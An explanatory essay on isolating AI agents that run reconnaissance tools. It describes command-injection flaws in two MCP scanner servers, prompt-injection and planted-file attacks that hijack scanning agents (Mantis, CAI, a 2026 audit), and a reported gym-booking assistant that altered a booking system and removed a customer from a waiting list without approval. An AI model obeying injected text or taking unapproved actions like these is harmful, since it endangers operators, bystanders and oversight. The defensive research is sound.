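# Sandboxing reconnaissance tools run by AI agents

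## What reconnaissance agents do and why their tools need isolation

Reconnaissance is the part of a security test in which testers find out which machines are on a network, which programs those machines offer to others, and where the weak points may lie. AI agents now run reconnaissance tools, such as port scanners and web crawlers. In an agent, a language model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which then chooses again. Sandboxing the tools means running them in an environment, the sandbox, that limits which files, privileges, networks and resources they can use.

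A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. Rahul Dev T Y and Nath (2026), in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents*, divide it into reconnaissance, scanning, vulnerability identification, exploitation, post-exploitation and reporting. Reconnaissance and scanning overlap, and people in the field often use one word for both. Permission separates a test from an attack. The target's owner sets a scope, which defines the addresses, names and actions that the test may include. An online shop might authorise scans of its own web servers but forbid password guessing and any testing of the company that handles its checkout payments.

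### What a port scan sends and learns

Reconnaissance can be passive, where the tester records traffic already passing on a network without sending any, or active, as in a port scan. Every machine on a network has an address, and each program on it that accepts connections listens at a numbered port, usually 80 or 443 for web servers and 22 for the remote-login service SSH. A port scanner sends packets to many ports, and the replies show what is there.

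The widely used port scanner nmap performs a SYN scan by default. An ordinary TCP connection opens with three packets: the caller sends a SYN, the other machine returns a SYN/ACK, and the caller confirms. In a SYN scan, nmap sends the SYN and notes the reply but does not complete the connection. A SYN/ACK means the port is open, with a program listening on it, and a refusal means it is closed. If there is no reply, nmap lists the port as filtered, because a firewall or some other obstacle is probably discarding the packets and the scan cannot determine whether the port is open.

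A port number alone is weak evidence of what is running. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published in 2008 by the US standards agency NIST, describes two ways to learn more. In version scanning, the scanner opens a connection and records the banner, a line of text that many services send when a client connects and that often contains the program's name and version. In operating-system fingerprinting, the scanner sends normal, abnormal and illegal packets and compares the replies with the known traits of different operating systems.

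The reference guide for Nmap includes a sample scan of scanme.nmap.org, a machine that the project keeps for practice. The 14.4-second scan found 995 closed ports, two filtered ports and three open ones. It identified an SSH server and an Apache web server on the open ports, both with exact version numbers, and reported the operating system as Linux 2.6. The output also includes the title of the machine's web page, "Go ahead and ScanMe!" The target's owner wrote that title, which is harmless here, and the scanner copied it word for word into its results.

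### One turn of the loop

Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) studied twelve open-source agents for offensive security in *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* and found that, behind the user interface, two components do nearly all the work. The orchestrator communicates with the model, holds keys and memory, and issues tool calls. The worker is the environment where the tools run and from which they contact the target. In most of the twelve agents, it is a copy of Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with many security tools. Both components usually run on the host, the operator's own machine.

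Suppose an operator asks such an agent to list the web servers in a range of 256 addresses. The orchestrator sends the model the request and a description of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call to scan these addresses on ports 80 and 443. If its developers wrote a scope check, the orchestrator compares the call with the scope. It then turns the call into a command for the worker. The worker runs nmap, which sends packets to the target, receives the replies, and prints a table of results. The orchestrator adds that table to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. One server appears to run an old version of its software, so the model calls for a closer scan of that machine, and the loop starts again.

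Many orchestrators reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic. A program called an MCP server offers the tools to the model. An MCP server for nmap might offer a single tool that takes an address and a list of ports and builds the nmap command from them.

The worker is usually a container, a group of processes that has its own view of files and the network but shares the host's kernel. The kernel, the core of the operating system, allocates memory, opens files and sends packets for every other program. When nmap runs in a container, it reads the container's copy of a configuration file, not the host's, but the host's kernel still sends its packets. Sharing the kernel makes containers lightweight and quick to start, but it also means that a kernel flaw can let a process escape the container.

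### Four reasons for isolation

The tool reads data that the target controls, as scanners without a model already did. PortSwigger's *AI-powered scanner vulnerabilities* explains that a traditional scanner matches responses against known patterns, while a scanner built on a language model interprets the text of the page and plans its next step from it. This allows prompt injection, in which text in the data a model reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example from recruitment. A company uses a model to score job applications, and one candidate hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. In reconnaissance, an attacker can hide such a sentence in a banner, a page title or a customer review.

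SQL injection looks similar to prompt injection, and web developers largely solved it by passing instructions and data to the database separately. David C argues that nobody can do the same for a language model, because it predicts the next fragment of text from everything that came before and has no separate place for instructions. He thinks prompt injection may never go away entirely, and he would judge its impact by the worst an attacker could do with direct control of the model's tools. By that measure, the potential impact is alarming for an agent whose main tool is a command line on a machine full of hacking software. Researchers have hijacked scanning agents through the systems those agents were testing.

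Some scans also need privileges that ordinary programs lack. Nmap sends a lone SYN packet through a raw socket, which lets a program build its own network packets instead of asking the kernel for a normal connection. According to Nmap's *Port Scanning Techniques and Algorithms*, most scan types are open only to privileged users for this reason, which on Unix systems has meant root, the administrator account. Linux divides the administrator's power into capabilities that can be granted separately. An operator can give a scanner CAP_NET_RAW, the capability for raw packets, and withhold others, such as the power to load new code into the kernel. Nmap's *Command-line Flags* notes that when nmap lacks the privilege for raw packets, it switches to a connect scan, which opens full connections through the kernel.

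Agent developers have tended to grant broad privileges. Worker processes are the programs most exposed to hostile data, yet Pasquini and colleagues report that these processes had administrator rights inside the container in every agent they tested. They argue that each extra capability weakens the isolation between container and host.

Reconnaissance traffic can also harm people who have no part in the test. Most sandboxes protect the machine they run on, but a scanner's packets leave the sandbox by design, and file isolation has no effect on them after that. NIST warns that active scanning can slow a network or cause it to drop packets, and that some scans make older systems fail; industrial equipment can be especially fragile. It is also easy to scan the wrong addresses. In Nmap's notation, changing the /24 after an address to /16 expands the scan from 256 addresses to 65,536. The Nmap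 guide recommends printing the list of targets and their names before sending anything, so as not to scan "the wrong company's network", and the program has an option for excluding critical servers and subnets that other people administer. These precautions work only if whoever writes the command uses them. An egress gateway, a filter outside the worker through which all its outgoing traffic must pass, applies to every command, even if the exclusions were forgotten.

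A model, rather than a person, picks the commands. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus software that equips it with tools for "a range of discretionary actions", and adds that people may deploy such systems with little or no oversight. Operators want this discretion, but it means that nobody can list a run's commands in advance.

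### What changes from a human at the same scanner

Human testers run the same nmap as agents do, with the same privileges and against the same possibly hostile machines. They have long done this carefully from ordinary laptops, often without much of a sandbox, and their profession has not considered it reckless. An operator might fairly ask why an agent should need more isolation.

One reason these tools need isolation is that the person running them used to do much of the safety work. Rahul Dev T Y and Nath observe that tools such as nmap automated single tasks while the thinking stayed with the analyst. A human tester who finds an odd sentence in a banner does not mistake it for an order from her employer, and she notices when a name in the results belongs to a different company. According to *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a response by the AI company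 Perplexity to NIST's request, the designers of desktop computers gave users broad powers because they assumed that most people act in good faith, that the prospect of audits and real-world consequences deters many of the rest, and that people act slowly. None of these assumptions holds for an agent. A stranger's text can redirect it, no court can punish it, and it can start a scan of thousands of machines before its operator has finished reading the previous result.

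Operators can restore human oversight by requiring approval for each command. Anthropic (2026), in its response to NIST, calls such approvals an important backstop but warns that when an agent takes hundreds of actions in a session, users get into the habit of clicking through the prompts, and the approvals no longer provide a real check. Reconnaissance seems particularly prone to this problem because it consists of many small, similar steps, most of them dull.

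*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting. Least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task requires, is decades old. With a human tester, an operator could apply it loosely and rely on the tester's judgement for the rest.

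### Misbehaviour and compromise

A reconnaissance agent can misbehave or be compromised. It misbehaves when it errs or exceeds its task with no attacker present. It is compromised, or hijacked, when an attacker steers it or its tools. NIST's request makes much the same distinction, between attacks on a model and risky behaviour by a model that nobody has tampered with.

In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, drew attention to a press report about an AI assistant that was supposed to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system so that it could reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. Its user had approved none of this. Anthropic describes a milder example, in which an agent without access to email passes on a message by editing the description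 of a calendar invitation. That agent does not malfunction or exceed its permissions. Agents are useful because they find ways to complete a task that the user did not spell out, so developers cannot simply train the tendency away. A scanning agent with the same tendency might follow a link from an authorised website to a supplier's server and scan that too, because the supplier looked relevant.

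Compromise can begin with the target, as in prompt injection, or with a tool. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warns that a tool can send arbitrary instructions back to the model along with its results. A tampered MCP server is therefore dangerous both because it runs its own code and because everything it returns enters the model's context. The guidance also describes the "confused deputy", a trusted program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. A hijacked scanner inside a company network closely fits this description. PortSwigger points out that such scanners often hold logged-in sessions and can reach internal services that outsiders cannot contact directly.

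Misbehaviour and compromise need largely different remedies at the source. Developers reduce misbehaviour with clearer instructions and better training, and they guard against compromise by vetting their tools and trying to teach models to distrust what they read. The sandbox boundary works the same way for both. A gateway that checks addresses against a list will drop a packet to a forbidden address whether the model misread the scope or an attacker manipulated it into running the scan. Anthropic argues more generally that the execution environment's limits hold whatever the model decides to attempt.

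Pasquini and colleagues treat a deliberate attacker as the worst case of misbehaviour and conclude that a system which stays contained under attack is, by construction, also robust against accidents. This reasoning is sound for the host, its keys and outside networks, but weaker for the target. The sandbox has to let the worker reach the target for the test to run, so an aggressive scan can crash an old in-scope server without crossing any boundary. Limits on the rate and type of scan reduce that risk but do not remove it.

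Even perfectly configured containment also does not affect whether the agent's findings are true. NIST wrote in 2008 that the information from network discovery is seldom completely accurate, and that scanning is highly automated but interpretation is not. Scans miss machines that are switched off, and Nmap's *Port Scanning Techniques* notes that some machines do not answer probes as internet standards require. Administrators can change a banner to hide what a server runs, and an attacker who controls the target can do the same to mislead. The model may also misread accurate results.

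Isolation can also introduce errors into scan results. With full privileges, nmap looks for live machines on a remote network by sending four kinds of probe, two of them variants of ping. If the sandbox denies it raw packets, nmap only tries to connect to ports 80 and 443, so a machine that answers pings but discards traffic to those two ports is missing from the results. If an egress gateway silently drops a probe to a port, nmap marks the port as filtered, just as it would if the target's firewall had dropped the probe.

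## Two scanner interfaces that let callers run any command

An MCP server that lets a model run port scans has to turn the model's request into an nmap command. Two open-source servers, HexStrike AI and nmap-mcp-server, built this command carelessly, so callers could make them run other commands too. HexStrike AI gives a model more than 150 security tools, and nmap-mcp-server gives it only nmap. Both flaws have entries in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known software vulnerabilities.

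Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!) disclosed the HexStrike flaw on 30 November 2025. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35028* (2025) explains that the server put a caller's arguments into a command without checking them and ran it with the server's own privileges, typically root. AHA! rated the severity at 9.1 out of 10. The project had about five thousand GitHub stars at the time, and AHA! thinks other AI security products probably include HexStrike.

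The second flaw, CVE-2026-3484, became public on 3 March 2026. Chen (2026), in *PhialsBasement nmap-mcp-server &lt;=1.0.1 Command Injection*, reported that nmap-mcp-server built its nmap commands unsafely from user-controlled text, so an attacker could run any command with the server's privileges. This project is far smaller, with 19 stars in mid-2025 according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

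### How an argument becomes a command

Both servers passed their commands to a shell, the program that interprets what people type at a command line. A shell splits a line of text into words and gives some characters special meanings, such as ending one command and beginning the next, or sending a command's output to a file. If a developer pastes a caller's value into the line, the shell interprets the special characters in that value too, because nothing in the line marks which part came from the caller. In an attack called command injection, a caller supplies a value that contains a command separator and the name of another program, and the shell runs nmap and then that program.

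A server can also start nmap without a shell by giving the operating system the program's name and a list of separate arguments. The same hostile value then reaches nmap as a single argument, which nmap tries to read as an address or a port and rejects. nmap-mcp-server runs on Node.js, which supports both methods. Node.js Security explains that `exec` starts a shell to interpret the command, whereas `execFile` starts the program directly. The vulnerable version of nmap-mcp-server used `exec`.

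An argument list keeps instructions separate from data, so it reliably prevents command injection. Prompt injection may never have an equally reliable fix, and the two attacks can be combined. A sentence in a web page can cause a model to call the scanner with a hostile argument, which a flawed server then runs as a command on the operator's machine.

An argument list guarantees only that nmap is the program that starts. Nmap still interprets its own options, which can make it run scripts and read or write files, so a caller who can choose any option may do much more than scan.

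Checkmarx describes the same mistake outside MCP servers, in Cybersecurity AI (CAI), a security-testing agent that can open SSH connections to other machines. CAI passed the username, hostname and port to a shell, so an attacker who could manipulate any of these values could run commands on the machine running CAI. An agent may well copy these values from a system it is testing, which would let whoever controls that system choose them.

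### One flaw, scored from 5.3 to 8.8

CIRCL's *CVE-2026-3484 (GCVE-0-2026-3484)* (2026), an entry in a database kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, gives several severity scores for the nmap-mcp-server flaw. On the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10, VulDB, the vulnerability database that registered the flaw, scored it 5.3 and 6.3. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it 8.8 on the same scale.

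VulDB's two scores differ because it used two versions of the scoring system. Its judgements were the same both times, but they produce a score of 5.3 under version 4.0 and 6.3 under version 3.1. NVD also used version 3.1, so the gap between its 8.8 and VulDB's 6.3 reflects a real disagreement.

For a flaw like this one, CVSS version 3.1 adds a subscore for how easily an attacker can exploit it to a subscore for the damage, then rounds up to one decimal place. VulDB and NVD both judged that an attacker can work over a network, needs only a low level of access beforehand and does not need a user's help, which gives an exploitability subscore of 2.8. But VulDB rated the effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability as low, for a damage subscore of 3.4, while NVD rated all three as high, for 5.9.

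NVD's rating seems better suited to a server running directly on someone's computer. In CVSS, a low effect on confidentiality means that the attacker obtains some protected information but cannot choose which. Someone who can run any command can read anything the server's account can read. The low ratings would fit a server confined to a container with little worth reading. VulDB's written description calls the flaw "critical", although its own scores put it in the medium range.

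HexStrike's score of 9.1 also depends on assumptions. AHA! scored the server in its default state, which requires no authentication, so it assumed an attacker with no prior access. The group rated the effects on confidentiality and integrity as high but recorded no effect on availability. That is strange, since anyone who can run commands as root can shut the machine down. A high availability rating would have raised the score to 9.8.

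### The same request on a host and in a container

AHA! warns that an attacker who reaches the server over a network can achieve "a total compromise of the MCP server's environment". The severity depends on what that environment contains.

HexStrike's installation instructions, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, create a Python virtual environment and then start the server directly with Python. The virtual environment keeps the project's Python libraries separate from others but does not restrict file or network access. Suppose an operator runs the server as root on her laptop, and it receives a request for a port scan with a second command hidden in the extra arguments. The server assembles the command line, and the shell runs the scan and then the second command, both as root.

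That command can read every file on the laptop, including the paid API key for the model, saved logins and reports on earlier clients. It can install a program that remains after the scan ends. It can also contact any machine the laptop can reach, perhaps including those on the operator's company network. The operator may see only a normal table of open ports while this happens.

Now suppose she runs the same server in a container and gives it no keys, client files or folders from the host. The same request still makes the shell run the second command as root, but only inside the container. That command can access the scanning tools and the current job's results. When the test is over, she deletes the container and starts the next job from a clean copy.

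The attacker starts with access to a disposable set of tools rather than the laptop, but can still do harm from inside the sandbox. The attacker's command can falsify the scan results and add text that the model will then read. It can also send traffic that appears to come from the operator, both to the target and, without an egress gateway, to anyone else on the internet. A kernel flaw could let it escape to the host.

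### When the flaw gives an attacker something new

This may not have been much of a security failure, because HexStrike exists to run hacking tools at a model's request. PolicyLayer's *Hexstrike Ai MCP server* lists `execute_command` among the server's tools, and a model with access to it can already run any command. An attacker who has hijacked the model can have it call `execute_command` instead of hiding a command in a scan.

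The flaw does matter if the operator has withheld `execute_command`. Some AI applications let users approve tools by name, so a cautious operator might allow port scans automatically but review every use of `execute_command`. Because of the flaw, allowing port scans automatically also allows any other command to run without her review.

It also matters whether other people can reach the server. HexStrike has two programs: a small one that the AI application starts, and a larger one that listens on a network port and runs the tools. The small program forwards requests to the larger one, but anything that can reach the port can send requests without going through the model. AHA! regards a server reachable over the network as the project's normal configuration. The examples in the installation instructions connect from the same machine, but they don't show whether other machines can connect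 too.

For an exposed server, the lack of authentication looks like the more serious defect. Even if a developer fixed the argument handling, a stranger who can reach the port could presumably still use the server to run a command in the documented way.

Unlike the other interface, nmap-mcp-server's was supposed to restrict what the model could do. The server offers a single tool, `run_nmap_scan`, so someone who connects it to a desktop assistant without a shell has agreed only to let the model scan networks. The flaw turned that permission into control of the user's account, or of the whole machine if the server ran as root. In this respect it broke a more important restriction than the other flaw did, although its published scores were lower.

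An attacker would probably have to go through the model, although the CVE entry describes the attack as remote. According to the source code in Glama's directory of MCP servers, the server opens no network port and exchanges messages only with the program that started it. Chi writes in *MCP STDIO Command Injection*, an article on a vendor's blog, that developers often dismiss reports of such flaws for this reason, but that such a server is exploitable as soon as its model reads text an attacker controls. That is slightly too strong, since the text must also persuade the model to pass on the hostile argument, and models sometimes refuse. Still, a scanner's user has little reason to rely on a refusal, because the scanner's job is to bring back text from strangers' machines.

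### What researchers demonstrated, and what developers repaired

There are no confirmed reports that anyone has used either flaw to harm a victim. AHA! published two working demonstrations against HexStrike. According to a note in GCVE (2025), another vulnerability database, the demonstrations reveal which account the server runs under and the machine's file of user accounts. This proves that the server runs a caller's commands.

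The US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed each flaw the day after publication, so its findings do not cover the months that followed. For HexStrike, it recorded that a public demonstration existed, that attackers could automate the attack and that the technical impact was total. For nmap-mcp-server, it recorded no exploitation, judged the attack hard to automate and called the impact partial. NVD has since labelled the public discussion of the nmap-mcp-server flaw as exploit material. Wiz's *CVE-2026-3484*, a page that the security company marks as AI-generated, also mentions a public demonstration but no confirmed attacks.

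CIRCL also displays a statistical forecast of exploitation. In September 2026, the forecast chance of someone exploiting the nmap-mcp-server flaw within 30 days was about 2.8 per cent, higher than for about 86 per cent of the vulnerabilities in the same system. This is a model's estimate, not a report of actual exploitation. A lack of reports also proves little about either server, since a small operator might never notice an extra command or tell anyone about it.

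The developer of nmap-mcp-server did fix the cause. The code on Glama uses `execFile` with an argument list, so a shell no longer interprets the caller's text. The code also contains a list of permitted nmap options, but this barely restricts callers. It accepts an unlisted option unless the option contains one of eleven characters that a shell might treat specially. Those characters are mostly harmless without a shell. Many powerful nmap options contain none of them, so the code accepts those options.

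The repaired server also accepts any text as the target, so a hijacked model can use it to scan a stranger's network with a well-formed command. A narrower scanning interface would set the permitted addresses and options in advance. Wiz reports that the project's owner added a warning about prompt injection, advised people not to use the server and archived the code on 1 June 2026.

It is unclear whether HexStrike has been fixed. AHA! wrote to the developer on 1 October 2025 and again on 20 November, ten days before publishing its advisory. When Ecosyste.ms checked in January 2026, the code had last changed on 6 November, after the first private report but before the advisory. Neither the advisory nor NVD's *CVE-2025-35028 Detail* (2025), last modified in April 2026, lists a patch. AutomationSwitch's *HexStrike AI* (2026), a directory entry from May, records one change in the preceding month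 but doesn't describe it. The project had 8,695 stars by then.

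## Agents hijacked by the systems they were scanning

Scanned machines could attack their scanners before language models came into use. In *Never Trust Your Victim*, Valenza, Costa and Armando (2020) tested 78 scanning programs and websites and found that 36 could carry an attack from the scanned machine to the person who started the scan. Researchers have since hijacked AI agents in much the same way, through the scanned machines' replies, which the agents' models read.

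### Attacks through a scanner's report

Many scanners present their results as a web page. A web server often names its software in a header, a line of its reply that comes before the page itself, and the scanner copies that name into its report. The server's owner can replace the name with a script, a small program that a browser can run. If the scanner copies the script unchanged, it runs in the browser of the user who requested the scan when she opens the report. This is a form of cross-site scripting (XSS), a common flaw in websites.

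Valenza and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls the scanned machine but cannot see the scanner's internals or make anyone start a scan. They built RevOK to test scanners under these conditions. RevOK answers a scanner's requests with realistic replies that contain unique, harmless strings, then looks for those strings in the scanner's report. If a string appears, the target can write to that part of the report. RevOK then repeats the scan with a harmless test script in place of the string and checks whether the browser displaying the report runs it.

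In 67 of the 78 systems, text from the target reached the report. RevOK varied 14 parts of the reply and found the most vulnerabilities, 26, through the header that names the server's software. It found only one through the body of the page. Developers knew that a page body would contain code, so they cleaned it or left it out of the report, but apparently few of them expected code in the name of a web server.

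The most serious case was Metasploit Pro, a penetration-testing product from the security company Rapid7. It runs on the tester's machine, and its web interface contains the scan reports and the controls. A script in a report could therefore operate the controls, including a console that runs commands on the machine as root. If a tester scanned a hostile web server and viewed the results, the server's owner could take full control of the tester's computer. Rapid7 fixed the flaw in May 2020.

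A program can reliably prevent XSS if, before displaying untrusted text, it converts the characters that a browser would treat as code. Nmap copied the target's text from all 14 parts of the reply, and RevOK found no vulnerability in it. Of the 67 systems that copied text from the target, 31 were safe to view in a browser. But prompt injection has no comparable remedy, and an agent that used any of those 31 would still pass the target's words to its model.

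### Decoys that attack the attacking agent

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a program that uses prompt injection as a defence. Mantis runs on the defender's machine and adds decoys, which are fake services with obvious weaknesses, such as a file server that accepts anonymous logins or a web login page open to SQL injection.

When an agent breaks into a decoy, Mantis adds a prompt injection to the reply and hides it from human readers. Mantis waits for the break-in because an innocent visitor is unlikely to exploit the decoy. The researchers also found that agents were easier to steer once they seemed to be making progress.

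The defender chooses what the injection should achieve. In a counterstrike, it leads the agent to run a command that gives the defender control of the machine the agent runs on. In a tarpit, it sends the agent to search an endless tree of fake folders, which wastes the attacker's time and money.

The researchers tested Mantis against PentestGPT, an assistant that suggests the next step of a penetration test to a human. They added a component that carried out the suggestions automatically, and ran the resulting agent with OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The targets were three beginner-level practice machines, which made the test harder for Mantis because the agent needed only a few steps to succeed. Without Mantis, the agent succeeded in 58 of 60 attacks.

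The researchers ran 240 attacks with Mantis in place, ten for each combination of model, machine, decoy and aim. The agent broke into the real service in 15 of them. Mantis achieved its aim in 224, or 93.3 per cent, according to the paper's results table, although the text gives about 95.5 per cent. The counterstrike worked in 117 of 120 attacks and the tarpit in 107 of 120.

The agent usually began with a port scan and then attacked the service that looked weakest. A decoy could therefore catch it by appearing in the scan results as the easiest way in. Once inside the tarpit, the agent never tried to turn back. Listing more folders at each level could also raise the attacker's bill, because the model's provider charges for the text the model reads.

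Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese acknowledge that an attacker who sandboxes the agent heavily would lose little to a counterstrike, which is one reason they built the tarpit. A sandbox can likewise protect an honest operator's machine from a counterstrike, but it will not protect her budget unless it also limits the length and cost of a run. She could well encounter a Mantis decoy, because penetration testers have permission to exploit weak services, and Mantis treats anyone who exploits a decoy as an attacker.

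### Fourteen attacks on CAI

The Mantis experiments used an agent that the researchers had assembled themselves. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) attacked CAI, the security-testing agent with the unsafe SSH connections. CAI already had thousands of users. Mayoral-Vilches works at Alias Robotics, which develops CAI. Rynning, who works at Oracle, had discovered the weakness and reported it to the project.

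In the main example, CAI examined a web server whose first reply looked ordinary, then fetched a page containing text written to look like a vulnerability report, with an instruction to run a disguised command. CAI labelled the page as data before giving it to the model, but the agent still announced that it had found a vulnerability in the target, decoded the command and prepared to run it. The command would have given the server's owner control of the tester's machine.

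The researchers intercepted that command before it ran, so the example shows what the agent decided to do but not a completed takeover. Another of their attacks made the agent send its environment variables (the settings that programs on a machine share), including an API key, to the test server.

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning suspect that the label made matters worse, because the model took it as a sign that the content was trustworthy. They did not compare labelled pages with unlabelled ones, so this remains a guess. The experiment does show that a label alone was not enough.

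The researchers tried 14 variants of the attack, ten times each. The paper reports a success rate of 100 per cent because every variant worked at least once, but 128 of the 140 individual attempts succeeded, or 91.4 per cent. The paper also reports that compromise took less than 20 seconds. That was true of the main example, but the average over all the attacks was 20.1 seconds, and one group of attacks took up to 30. An operator is unlikely to notice and stop an attack even within 30 seconds.

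The researchers then added a defence with four layers. The first ran CAI's tools in a container. The second searched web replies for signs of injection before the model read them. The third stopped the agent from saving scripts that contained disguised commands. The fourth checked the model's inputs and outputs, using both fixed patterns and AI. With all four layers, none of the 140 attempts succeeded.

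This zero is weak evidence that the defence would stop other attacks, because the researchers tested it on the same 14 attacks they had used to expose the weakness. They report no test in which someone who knew about the filters tried to get round them. One filter looks for a phrase that appears in their own test pages, which a real attacker could avoid by using different words.

The paper also does not measure each layer's effect separately. A container limits what the model's commands can reach, but it cannot stop the model from obeying an injected instruction, so the filters were probably responsible for the zero result. They are also the layer a new attack is most likely to evade. The researchers call the protection fragile and expect each new model capability to create possible ways around it.

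### Compromise without an injected instruction

By 2026, injections like those Mantis used had mostly stopped working. Pasquini, who also led the Mantis research, and colleagues report in their audit that modern models reliably recognise them. So they tried an attack with no injected instruction. They placed a file on a server they controlled and watched whether agents testing the server would download and run it.

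The researchers rebuilt ten of the study's twelve agents in a single framework, leaving out two that they could not reproduce faithfully. They copied each agent's core tools and its system prompt, the developers' standing instructions to the model. They then ran every combination of the ten agents, six models and three decoy servers once, for a total of 180 runs. The models were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6.

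Each run used two new containers, one for the server and one for the agent. The researchers asked the agent for a full penetration test and gave it up to 70 turns. The planted file left a marker in the agent's container if the agent ran it, so the researchers could check whether the attack had worked without relying on what the agent wrote.

Agents ran the attacker's file in 176 of the 180 runs (97.8 per cent), even though they inspected it first. In the other four, the model refused to begin the penetration test (Gemini 3.1 Pro three times and GPT-5.5 once). The models' safety training therefore prevented four tests that an honest operator might have wanted, but did not protect any operator whose test went ahead.

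The 97.8 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often agents would fall for such a trap in practice, because the researchers designed all three servers for this purpose and each server was the whole target, leaving the agent little else to investigate. They ran each combination only once, so the trial cannot show how much a particular agent's behaviour varies. They also tested rebuilt agents rather than the complete products, although they checked the attack by hand from start to finish. The result was almost the same across six models from different developers, so it is unlikely to be due to a weakness in one model.

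### Why this weakens text filters

A filter against prompt injection checks for text written to instruct the model. CAI's filter checked for suspicious phrases, disguised commands and similar signs. The decoy servers in the 2026 trial contained no such instruction. The agent itself chose to run the file because it seemed useful for advancing the test.

A stricter filter would not easily solve this. To keep the agent away from the file, it would have to remove ordinary information about what the server contains, which reconnaissance is meant to collect. Methods that mark outside text as data or train a model to ignore instructions in it face the same difficulty, because an agent could treat the text as data, ignore any instructions in it, and still run the file.

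Pasquini and colleagues conclude that protection against this attack depends on the agent either recognising the file as harmful or declining to run it. All the agents in the trial were built for full penetration tests and could run commands freely. An operator who needs only reconnaissance can more simply give the agent a single tool, which starts port scans at permitted addresses. That agent cannot run a file from the target unless the tool has a flaw like the one in nmap-mcp-server. This protection does not depend on the model's judgement, but it is of little use for a full penetration test.

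### Will better models be enough?

There is good reason to hope that model developers will solve much of the problem. Mantis defeated GPT-4 and GPT-4o in most runs in 2024, but within two years the same kind of injection mostly failed. Pasquini and colleagues accept that future models may also get better at spotting planted files. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning take their own result of zero successful attacks as proof that effective countermeasures are technically feasible.

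The largest body of evidence here comes from a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*. The security company Gray Swan AI ran the competition with government institutes and several of the companies whose models it tested. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 situations, such as sorting email or fixing software. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no trace of it in the agent's final answer to the user.

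Attacks succeeded in 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and in 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, which suggests that operators cannot rely on general improvements in models to prevent these attacks.

These rates are not comparable with the 93 per cent for Mantis or the 97.8 per cent for the planted file. In those experiments, researchers repeated attacks they had already refined, whereas the competition counted every attempt, including early failures by people still experimenting. Its participants also had unusual advantages, because they could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their results as an upper limit on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn, not as a forecast of real attacks.

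No model was immune, however, and attackers can try again. If each attempt independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists a piece of text once will often resist it again. But an attacker can vary the text, and a scanning agent may read hundreds of banners and pages in one job. In the competition, successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate against every model, with no sign that the participants were running out of working attacks.

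Filters have a similar record. Dziemian and colleagues point to earlier research in which attackers who adapted their methods easily got past defences with reported attack success rates of zero. CAI's four layers have not been tested against such attackers. Pasquini and colleagues also expect better models to help attackers make planted files harder to detect.

Filters and training still help. A more resistant model might, for example, reduce a hundred hijacks to six. But neither measure limits the damage from the hijacks that still succeed, and a single one can compromise the host if the sandbox is weak. To scan strangers' machines, I would choose a well-isolated agent with an average model over a poorly isolated one with the best model available.

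### The same weakness in agents that review code

An agent can encounter hostile material without contacting a hostile machine. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now, a research institute that studies the social effects of AI, tested agents from Anthropic and OpenAI on the common defensive task of checking software from an unknown source for security problems. By hiding instructions in the material under review, they made the agents run an attacker's code on the user's machine, despite the agents' existing protections.

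This was an ordinary prompt injection, which modern models are supposed to recognise. AI Now's experiment shows that some such injections still work against widely used products. It does not contradict the claim that they now mostly fail, because AI Now gives no success rate in its policy brief.

A code reviewer is easier to isolate than a scanner. It can do much of its work on a copy of the files, with no network access beyond the connection between its orchestrator and the model. A scanner has to exchange traffic with the target, and that traffic can carry secrets out. PortSwigger describes a scanner that reads an internal page during its normal work, then posts what it found there as a public comment on the same website, following instructions in a planted product review. An egress gateway that checks only addresses would let the comment through, because the website is in scope. A ban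 on downloaded files would not help either, because the scanner runs no unfamiliar program.

AI Now argues, much as David C does, that developers cannot fix the weakness in the models themselves. It advises organisations not to use agents for cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. It also recommends against letting any agent that reads untrusted data run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems, including the machine it runs on. Like Anthropic, it doubts that human approval is enough.

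Pasquini and colleagues are equally pessimistic about the models, but they would keep using agents and design the rest of the system on the assumption that the model may act maliciously at any time. PortSwigger similarly advises assuming that an attacker can compromise the scanner's reasoning, giving the scanner its own test accounts instead of an administrator's, and enforcing access rules on the server.

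For most reconnaissance, sandboxing seems more reasonable than a ban. Much of the danger that AI Now describes comes from what the agent can reach, and an operator can limit that, for example by running the HexStrike server in a container. However, many existing agents isolate their workers poorly.

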